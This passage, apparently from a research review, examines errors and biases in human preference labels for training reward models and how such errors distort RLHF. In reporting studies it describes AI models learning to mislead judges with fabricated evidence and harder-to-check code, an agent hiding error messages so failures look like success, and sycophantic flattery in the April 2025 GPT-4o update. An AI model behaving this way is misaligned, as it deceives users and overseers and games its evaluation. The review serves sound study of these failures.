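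The advantage depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose a labeller's errors are independent and normally distributed, and when she scores the same answer twice, the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points. The noise in the difference between her scores for two separate answers then has the same standard deviation. If she really values one answer 40 points above the other, she will almost never put them in the wrong order. If the true gap is 10 points, she will get the order wrong about 25% of the time, and if she compares the pair twice, she will make the same choice only about 62% of the time.

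A labeller whose scores vary can therefore still choose consistently between clearly different answers, but less consistently between similar ones. The repeated comparisons fit this pattern, since people changed their minds more often when their first preference was slight. But even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time. None of these studies had the same people repeat both their choices and their scores for the same answers, so the evidence so far doesn't show that pairwise labels are steadier than scores.

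## Labellers who prefer the longer, surer or more flattering answer

To find an error that labellers share, such as believing whatever sounds confident, researchers have to check the answers directly, or vary the feature they suspect and see how the judgments change. They can't find it by repeating questions or measuring how often labellers agree.

### Confident tone and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did both in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers assertive and others cautious. Crowd workers then marked each answer for factual errors and other faults. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of fault.

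The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so tone seems to have misled the workers. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so independent fact-checkers would have made the comparison stronger.

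In an earlier part of the study, one group of workers marked errors and another scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group may have cared little about accuracy in a product description. Indifference is a poor explanation for the errors that workers missed in assertive answers, though, because those workers had been asked directly about facts.

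Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive.

### Length and formatting

A preference for longer answers is harder to call a mistake, because a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. They estimated how presentation features were associated with winning, after accounting for which model wrote each answer.

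With all the measured features included in the analysis, an answer's odds of winning were 11% higher for each standard deviation of extra bold text and 8.3% higher for each standard deviation of extra length. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6% for bold text and 52.0% for length. The odds were 16.8% higher for each standard deviation of more varied vocabulary, while lists had no clear association with winning.

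These features are hard to separate because long answers tend to have more formatting. When the researchers tested bold text alone, the figure was 27%. They didn't add bold text to existing answers and ask people to vote again, so the association may partly reflect better organisation.

Small associations can still change rankings. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with external benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted rankings measured capability any better. A developer who corrects for length may therefore remove some real quality along with the bias.

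Language models that judge answers may favour longer or formatted answers more than people do. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time, too close to half to show a preference in so few judgments. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people about which answer was better. In 248 of them, people chose a concise answer and GPT-4o chose a longer one.

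### Agreement with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether human preferences encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance that a labeller chose an answer.

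Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a labeller chose, but labellers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that a labeller would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed persuasively and one that explained why the user was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had no internet access and didn't necessarily share the user's belief, so when they chose the wrong answer, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them.

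The preference model for Claude 2 (a reward model trained on both human and AI judgments) made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. It scored the agreeable answer above a correction without an explanation in 95% of all cases, though a tendency to score fuller answers higher could explain part of that. These rates probably overstate how often ordinary sycophantic answers would score higher, because the researchers generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each prompt and used a preference model to pick the best.

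A user who says something true should usually hear that it is true, so agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether users' claims were valid and how agreeable the answers were. They did this for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

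| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Anthropic's data fit the second conclusion. People chose the more agreeable answer 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one for valid factual claims, but only 3.4 points more often for invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid.

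The judges' role may be part of the explanation. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so someone who has described a quarrel may want to hear that she was right, whereas Anthropic's workers only played the part of a user. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the judge's role.

### Too little time or expertise to check

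A labeller with three minutes to judge an answer about a long text can't check everything. She may reasonably look for a coherent argument and supporting quotations, since good answers often have both. This method becomes less reliable if a developer trains a model to produce answers that labellers approve of, because the model may learn to supply both without being right more often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this in experiments with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the first model's answers, with three minutes for each. They also hired ten students who could program to judge the second model's work, with ten minutes for each program and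 the option of running their own tests. Both groups earned more if they judged correctly.

The researchers compared judgments of each model's work before and after reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

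| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the answers more popular but barely more correct. In the first row, judges ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose by much more than their approval rate, although correctness hardly changed, so they must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepted more wrong ones.

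After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence, including invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the version from before training had passed 58.3%.

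When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. However, the researchers didn't vary the time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the judges would have done with more time. The judges also assessed one answer at a time, while labellers usually compare two, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

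Confidence may be a worse guide to accuracy in language models than in people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people overestimated their own accuracy by only four percentage points on average, far less than models of similar accuracy did. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. Both papers measured confidence as a number, not by how sure the wording sounded. Still, a labeller who trusts a sure-sounding model as much as a sure-sounding colleague is likely to make more mistakes.

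Labellers' doubts could help developers decide which judgments to check. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave relatively high marks for logic to arguments that generalised hastily, but were less confident about those marks. But this wouldn't catch every error. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges more often accepted wrong answers to the reading questions with complete confidence after the model had been trained.

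### Too little information to judge

Extra time doesn't help a labeller who can't see the information she needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The agent can hide error messages, so the log may be empty because the agent never tried to install the program or because it tried, failed and hid the failure.

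Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −6. A hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When the labeller sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it conceals a failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation. She therefore values an empty log at:

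0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.6

She prefers this to a visible error, which she values at −6. Now suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. A reward model that learns her values exactly will give the agent's two methods these average scores:

Show errors: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

Hide errors: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.6) = 4.2

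The true average for hiding errors is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, so showing them is better for the user. But training will favour hiding them unless the labeller thinks there is more than a 75% chance that an empty log hides a failure. She reported her preference between the two logs accurately, and other labellers with the same information and suspicions would agree. The error comes from training on her opinion of the log as if it were her opinion of what happened.

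Too much suspicion can also cause problems. If labellers assume that a log with little output means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to produce long logs that users don't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if training on a partial view favours behaviour that isn't the best, that behaviour must involve at least one of these two problems.

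Knowing exactly what labellers believe doesn't always solve the problem. In Lang and colleagues' version of the example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so labels based on the log can't show whether the user values those two successes differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

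The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

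Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the good results with users. It later said that releasing the version was the wrong decision.

The case is good evidence that people can approve of answers a developer later judges bad for them, but much weaker evidence about paid pairwise labels. ChatGPT users decide when to click, and they judge replies to their own messages, so the model is flattering the person who clicks. Paid labellers usually follow instructions and compare two answers to someone else's prompt. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

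OpenAI doesn't explain where its main reward signal came from. If it came partly from paid comparisons, those comparisons may have helped to restrain sycophancy. But the company says its tests with users look at side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users made such comparisons in this case, the results evidently didn't raise enough concern to stop the release.

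### A taste or a mistake?

A labeller's preference for a longer, warmer or more confident answer is a mistake if correcting a false belief about the answer would change her choice. Someone who picks a long answer because she enjoys the background detail has a taste for length, but someone who picks it because she wrongly assumes it is more accurate has made a mistake. Similarly, a grieving person may want comfort more than advice, but someone who asks whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine probably wouldn't choose a reassuring answer if she knew it was wrong.

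Whether a labeller's choice is an error also depends on the instructions. If she is asked to pick the more accurate answer and picks the kinder one, she may be expressing a real preference, but not the judgement she was asked for.

Fact checks can reveal some of these mistakes, especially if researchers show labellers the results and let them choose again. Hosking and colleagues' checks showed that crowd workers had missed errors, but not whether the workers would have changed their overall scores. Checks are also harder to interpret when answers differ in length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites several studies in which accuracy fell as models wrote more, and one in which longer descriptions contained no more hallucinations. Even if accuracy falls, a long answer with 18 true claims out of 20 may be more useful than a short one with five out of five, so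 someone who knows about the two errors and still prefers the long answer isn't necessarily mistaken.

If a preference fades when labellers have more time, it was probably a shortcut. This may have happened in the Compar:IA votes, where the association between bold text and winning was much smaller in conversations with several turns, while the one for varied vocabulary hardly changed. But users decided whether to continue, and a longer conversation doesn't prove that they read more carefully. A better test would randomly give labellers either three or thirty minutes and compare how often each group chose the longer or more confident answer.

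Experts can spot errors that ordinary labellers miss, but their judgments are also imperfect. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality. In about 67% of comparisons, practising lawyers preferred the piece that was meant to be better. Some of their other choices may have reflected mistakes or personal taste, but some of the supposedly better work may really have been worse.

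Later regret can reveal mistakes that nobody could have caught at the time. The user in the installation example will discover the hidden failure when she tries to run the program, and someone who enjoyed hearing that her business plan was brilliant may feel differently a year later. To detect such regret, researchers would have to ask the same people later whether they still stood by their choices. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't report asking users who had liked the new version whether they had changed their minds. Regret can also mislead, because how advice turns out depends partly on luck.

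## What wrong labels do to a reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how careless clicks and a shared liking for long answers change a reward model's scores differently, even when they produce the same number of wrong labels.

### Random flips shrink the differences

Suppose labellers would choose answer A over answer B with probability p if they never slipped, and random slips reverse a share e of the labels. A label favours A either because the labeller preferred A and didn't slip, or because she preferred B and did. The probability that a label favours A is therefore:

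(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

As long as e is below 0.5, the probability that a label favors A is above one half whenever p is, so a developer with enough labels still learns which answer people prefer. But the preference looks weaker than it is. If A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, p is 0.88. With e = 0.2, the probability that a label favors A falls to 0.73, and the best-fitting gap between the scores falls to about 0.99.

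Wide gaps shrink by a larger proportion than narrow ones. With e = 0.2, even a perfect answer wins only 80% of its comparisons with a terrible one, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A true gap of 5, for example, is fitted as 1.36.

Wrong labels can lead a developer to choose the worse model even if the reward model keeps every pair of answers in the right order. Suppose model X beats model Y by 5 points on one prompt, and Y beats X by 2 points on each of two others, so X is better by one point in total. After fitting to the wrong labels, X's lead on the first prompt is 1.36 points, and Y's leads on the other two add up to about 2. A developer who compares the models by their average reward will therefore choose Y.

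Random flips also make each label less informative. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the distance between the observed probability and one half by 1 − 2e, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure a weak preference equally well. That is 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are.

### Shared biases become part of the score

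Now suppose that labellers never slip, but judge each answer by its quality q plus b times its length. The probability that they prefer A to B is:

1 / (1 + e^−[(q(A) + b × length(A)) − (q(B) + b × length(B))])

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the error rate. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with q + b × length as the score. A flexible reward model with enough data will therefore learn that sum, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

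If labellers favour longer answers, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of a score that still includes the length bias. Suppose the bias, b, adds 0.5 to an answer's score per 100 words. A 100-word answer of quality 2 then scores 2.5, and a 300-word answer of quality 1.5 scores 3. Individual labellers choose the worse answer 62% of the time. A majority of three chooses it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 99% of the time.

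Testing the reward model on new labels from similar labellers won't reveal the problem, because the model will predict their choices very well. The labels would look the same if people really valued length, in which case the fitted score would be right.

### Errors that depend on the item

Many real errors depend on the item. A labeller may almost never misjudge a greeting but often prefer a confident wrong answer about medicine. The formula for random flips still applies to each pair of answers, but each pair has its own error rate e. If e is below 0.5, the reward model can still learn the right order. If e is above 0.5, it learns the wrong order, and extra labels reinforce that error.

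A reward model can learn the wrong order for some pairs even when the average error rate is low. Suppose labellers are wrong 80% of the time on one pair in ten and 2% of the time on the rest. Just under 10% of all labels are wrong, which would do little harm if the errors were spread evenly. But because most of the labels on a tenth of the pairs are wrong, the reward model learns the wrong order for those pairs.

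The labels alone can't show which pairs these are. If 74% of labellers choose A, it may be that 74% prefer A and no one made an error. The result would be the same if 90% preferred A and 20% of labels were wrong, or if 10% preferred A and 80% were wrong. Any method for correcting the labels has to assume something about the errors or use information from elsewhere.

### Experiments with flipped labels

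Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the training labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. These models were 79% to 95% as accurate as models trained on the original labels. The predicted probabilities of the models trained on flipped labels were closer to 0.5, as the formula for random flips implies.

These percentages make the reward models look more robust than they are, because guessing is right half the time. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

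Wu, whose experiment on secretly swapped choices appears above, flipped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. He trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but in 11% of test pairs it ranked the two answers in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, because some corrected mistakes and others created them.

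For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. The formula predicts that a true gap of 2 halves at about 20%, and a very small gap at 25%, so the larger model's gap shrank less than predicted. The formula assumes that a model fits the observed choices exactly, but a model that has seen each comparison only once may not.

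Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. He reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. Reversing the narrow ones changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the wide ones and 20% for a random 30%. This is worrying because people probably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a labeller who can't tell two answers apart is more likely to guess. Guessing gives the reward model no information about the pair, but it doesn't consistently teach the model the wrong order.

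Random errors may also strengthen a reward model's bias toward long answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when Wu flipped 30% of them. Random flips don't favour long answers, so the correlation probably rose because length is easier to learn than quality when labels are unreliable.

Some systematic errors do little damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on ordinal feedback, which records how strongly a labeller prefers an answer. When labellers' use of the scale shifted systematically, accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, was between 80.8% and 84.6%. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels and 53.2% with completely random ones. Such a shift probably changes how strong preferences look without favouring any particular kind of answer, whereas a bias towards length favours longer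 answers.

Accuracy measures the damage only indirectly, since developers care about the model they train with the reward. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier, which they treated as the truth. With clean labels, the reviews averaged 0.99. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels before fitting the reward model, the average fell to 0.78. The spread of the scores suggests that about a fifth of the reviews were negative and most of the rest were positive.

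Even a lower error rate may do harm in more complex tasks. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%.

### How sensitive is the reward to wrong assumptions about people?

Labellers never behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If a slightly wrong model of people could produce a completely wrong reward, learning from human judgments would be hopeless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but for rewards inferred from people's actions, such as steering a spacecraft, rather than from pairwise labels.

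They first prove that, when actions can vary continuously, any set of observed actions could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the model takes a high number as a sign that she values high numbers. She might value low numbers but have a peculiar attraction to the one high number she picked. Her behaviour would match the model except at that number, which is the only one the researcher observed.

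Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and prove a more reassuring result under an extra assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the probability of an observed action has a single peak as the assumed reward varies, and falls away from that peak at a minimum rate. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most:

(2/c) × D

Here D measures how far people's real behaviour is from the assumed model, averaged over the situations they face, and c measures how sharp the peak is. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, so gradual improvements to the model are worthwhile.

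The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, but it seemed to hold well enough in Hong and colleagues' experiments. They simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and collected data from ten real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. In each case, small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

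The length bias is consistent with this result, since an error of b × length is small if b is small. But the theorem doesn't limit the harm from acting on the learned reward, only the error in it. Hong and colleagues say they can't guarantee good performance without knowing where a developer will use the reward, because some environments can amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one.

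A known bias can be fairly harmless. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality itself. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk towards a small nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a large distant one. An algorithm that assumes she saw both will infer that the distant reward can't be much better. One that accounts for her short-sightedness won't. Similarly, a developer who knew b could subtract b × length from every score, but developers can't tell from the labels how much of people's liking for length is a mistake.

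### Why optimisation can amplify errors

Developers use a reward model to search for answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder they search, the more likely they are to find overrated answers.

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 99% of answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% contain a convincing fabrication and have a true quality of 0, but the reward model scores them 11. It still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, because it errs only when exactly one of the two answers contains a fabrication.

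| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of selecting a fabrication | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 47% | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 10.9 | 0.8 |

A moderate search improves the answers, but with 256 samples the developer nearly always selects a worthless one, even though the average reward is higher than with fewer samples. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

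Errors in a reward model do the most harm when they give bad answers the highest scores. Other errors can make selection less effective without making it harmful. Suppose that answer quality is normally distributed, the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance, and we select the highest-scoring of n answers. On average, half of the selected answer's apparent advantage will be error, but its true quality will still rise with n.

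Wu tested best-of-n sampling on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers to each. He chose answers with reward models trained with some labels flipped and judged them with one trained on the original labels. As he flipped more labels, the true improvement shrank, and with half of them flipped it disappeared. But each reward model's own scores kept rising with n, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

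This experiment shows that random label errors can remove the benefit of the search, but it doesn't show that they make answers worse. With half of the labels flipped, the selected answers were about as good as ones picked at random. A developer could have noticed this extreme case, because the reward model's accuracy on the original labels had fallen to chance. The judge may have missed some problems, because it learned from the original labels and would share any bias in them.

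The experiment on reading questions described earlier is better evidence of real harm, because judges accepted more wrong answers after the training. Wu also cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that the learned reward eventually diverged from the true one, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who found that RLHF can amplify sycophancy when labellers are biased towards it.

High accuracy on one test set doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise. In their Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks require the model to find the best of several answers. Chowdhury and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained model, but they measured accuracy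 on clean labels.

One defence is to stop the reward model from giving a few answers extreme scores. Lian and colleagues trained a reward model on pass-or-fail judgments of AI-generated videos. They trained it to score passing videos above failing ones, and added pairs of passing videos as ties. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, which discourages the model from scoring one passing video above another because of an incidental feature. The drawback is that the model learns less about which of two good videos is better.

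### Changing the training loss

An ordinary reward model is trained to minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. If a pair has only one label, training can keep reducing this loss by widening the gap between the two scores, even if the label is wrong.

**Label smoothing** limits this by treating each label as only partly reliable. If the assumed error rate is 10%, the loss counts a vote for A as 90% of a vote for A and 10% of a vote for B. The best-fitting gap for a single label is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, instead of infinity.

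However, smoothing repeats the shrinkage caused by random flips instead of undoing it. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels reduced a true gap of 2 to 0.99. Smoothing at the same rate reduces it further, to about 0.56. Smoothing can still help by stopping a large model from memorising individual mistakes.

**A noise-corrected loss** aims to recover the original gap. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label has the same known chance e of being wrong. They calculate the loss for the recorded label and for its reverse, then combine them:

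[(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, each recorded choice counts as 1.33 votes for the chosen answer and −0.33 votes for the other. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, its corrected total is 73 × 1.33 − 27 × 0.33, or about 88, which is an estimate of the votes A would have received without the errors. The correction is right on average but makes the estimate less precise. In Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, the number of labels needed grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

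The corrected loss worked best in their test with film reviews. When 40% of the labels were wrong, smoothing raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, smoothing lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.83, while the corrected loss raised it to 0.99, the same as with clean labels.

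These tests suited the method because the researchers had flipped the labels at random and knew the error rate. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, they assumed an error rate of 10%. DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51.2% with the corrected loss, 45.8% with the ordinary loss and 39.2% with smoothing.

Assuming too high an error rate can keep a reward model's scores from settling. Suppose the true score gap is 2 and 10% of labels are wrong, but the developer assumes 20%. About 80.5% of labels will favour A, and the correction turns this into 100.8%. No finite gap fits that figure, so training can keep reducing the loss by pushing the scores further apart. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, trying several rates and testing each on data held back from training. Existing estimates of noise in preference data aren't a safe substitute,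 because they often count honest disagreement as error.

**Item-dependent corrections** estimate a separate error rate for each pair. Xu and colleagues predict it from the answers' lengths, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the gap between the answers' scores. They first estimate the error rates from the language model early in its training, since models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. They then alternate between updating the error rates and updating the language model. A pair with an estimated error rate of 50% has no influence on training, and for a pair with a higher rate, the method can treat the recorded choice as evidence for the other answer.

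This suits labellers who make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. But Xu and colleagues measure the difference in length without recording which answer is longer, so their model can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ, but not that labellers favour the longer answer. They also assume that labellers know what they want and that outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, corrupt the labels afterwards, which doesn't describe a labeller who believes a fabricated statistic.

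### Filtering and relabelling

Developers can also change the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preferences made the reward model worse. Reversing suspect labels and label smoothing both helped, "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". Later reinforcement learning was also more stable when wrong and ambiguous labels had less influence on the reward model.

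The simplest way to find suspect labels is to see where a trained model disagrees with them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed these labels, which made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. On both datasets, DPO improved the model more with the reversed labels than with the originals. This suggests the changes corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but the method could reverse the honest choices of people with unusual tastes. If the model has learned a bias from the majority, relabelling will make the data more biased.

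Pan and colleagues take a different approach in SelectiveRM, their 2026 method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. It works on scores for single answers, not on comparisons:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
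3. The program calculates the cost of matching each labelled answer with each prediction. The cost is low if the texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted score.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the data and leaves the rest out. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, the share should be about 80%.
5. The reward model trains on the matched data, and the program repeats the process with the new predictions.

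A label that contradicts the labels of similar answers is hard to fit, so the program tends to drop it. The method therefore allows the error rate to vary between items, but assumes that correct labels are more consistent with those of similar answers than wrong labels are.

Pan and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in three datasets with low estimated noise. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the mean squared error on clean test data from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also beat 15 other methods on this measure, although the best of them came close.

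The gains were mostly smaller after reinforcement learning. For one 7-billion-parameter model, safety scores assigned by a language model rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark, from 0.658 to 0.684 on another and from 0.217 to 0.268 on a third. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail if errors are systematic. For example, if most labellers overrate long answers, their wrong labels will match neighbouring labels, and the program may drop the correct ones.

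Checking facts can catch mistakes that many labellers share. For Skywork-Reward-V2, annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code. Their verified labels guided a much larger relabelling effort in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on labels from language models, then tested it against the human-verified labels. For each pair where the reward model was wrong or had low confidence, the team looked for up to eight similar unverified pairs. Several language models labelled these pairs, given people's judgments of similar pairs, and the team added the new labels to the next round of training.

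In the second stage, which involved no people, the team used the resulting reward model and another trained only on verified labels to sort through tens of millions of further pairs. If the first reward model agreed confidently enough with a pair's original label, the team kept the pair without checking it again. The final dataset contained 26 million of the original 40 million pairs. Skipping these checks saves a lot of work, but it could also let through any error that the reward model and the original labels share.

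One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. Some of the improvement may come from the newer language models the team built on, but Liu and colleagues report that both careful curation and scale helped when they tested different versions of the data. They also compared several reward models that other teams had built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model using modified losses. None did better on average than Skywork's earlier model, which suggests that better labels may help more than a better loss, though Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison covers only one family of models.

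## Schemes to make labellers answer truthfully

If better labels help a reward model more than a better loss does, developers have a reason to examine labellers' incentives. A labeller may know which answer she prefers and lie to steer the model, or she may intend to be honest but not bother to read both answers. Truthful mechanisms, like those used to run auctions and assign school places, are designed to remove the incentive to lie. Preventing carelessness requires rewarding effort, which is hard to do when nobody knows the right answer.

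### Labellers who want to steer the model

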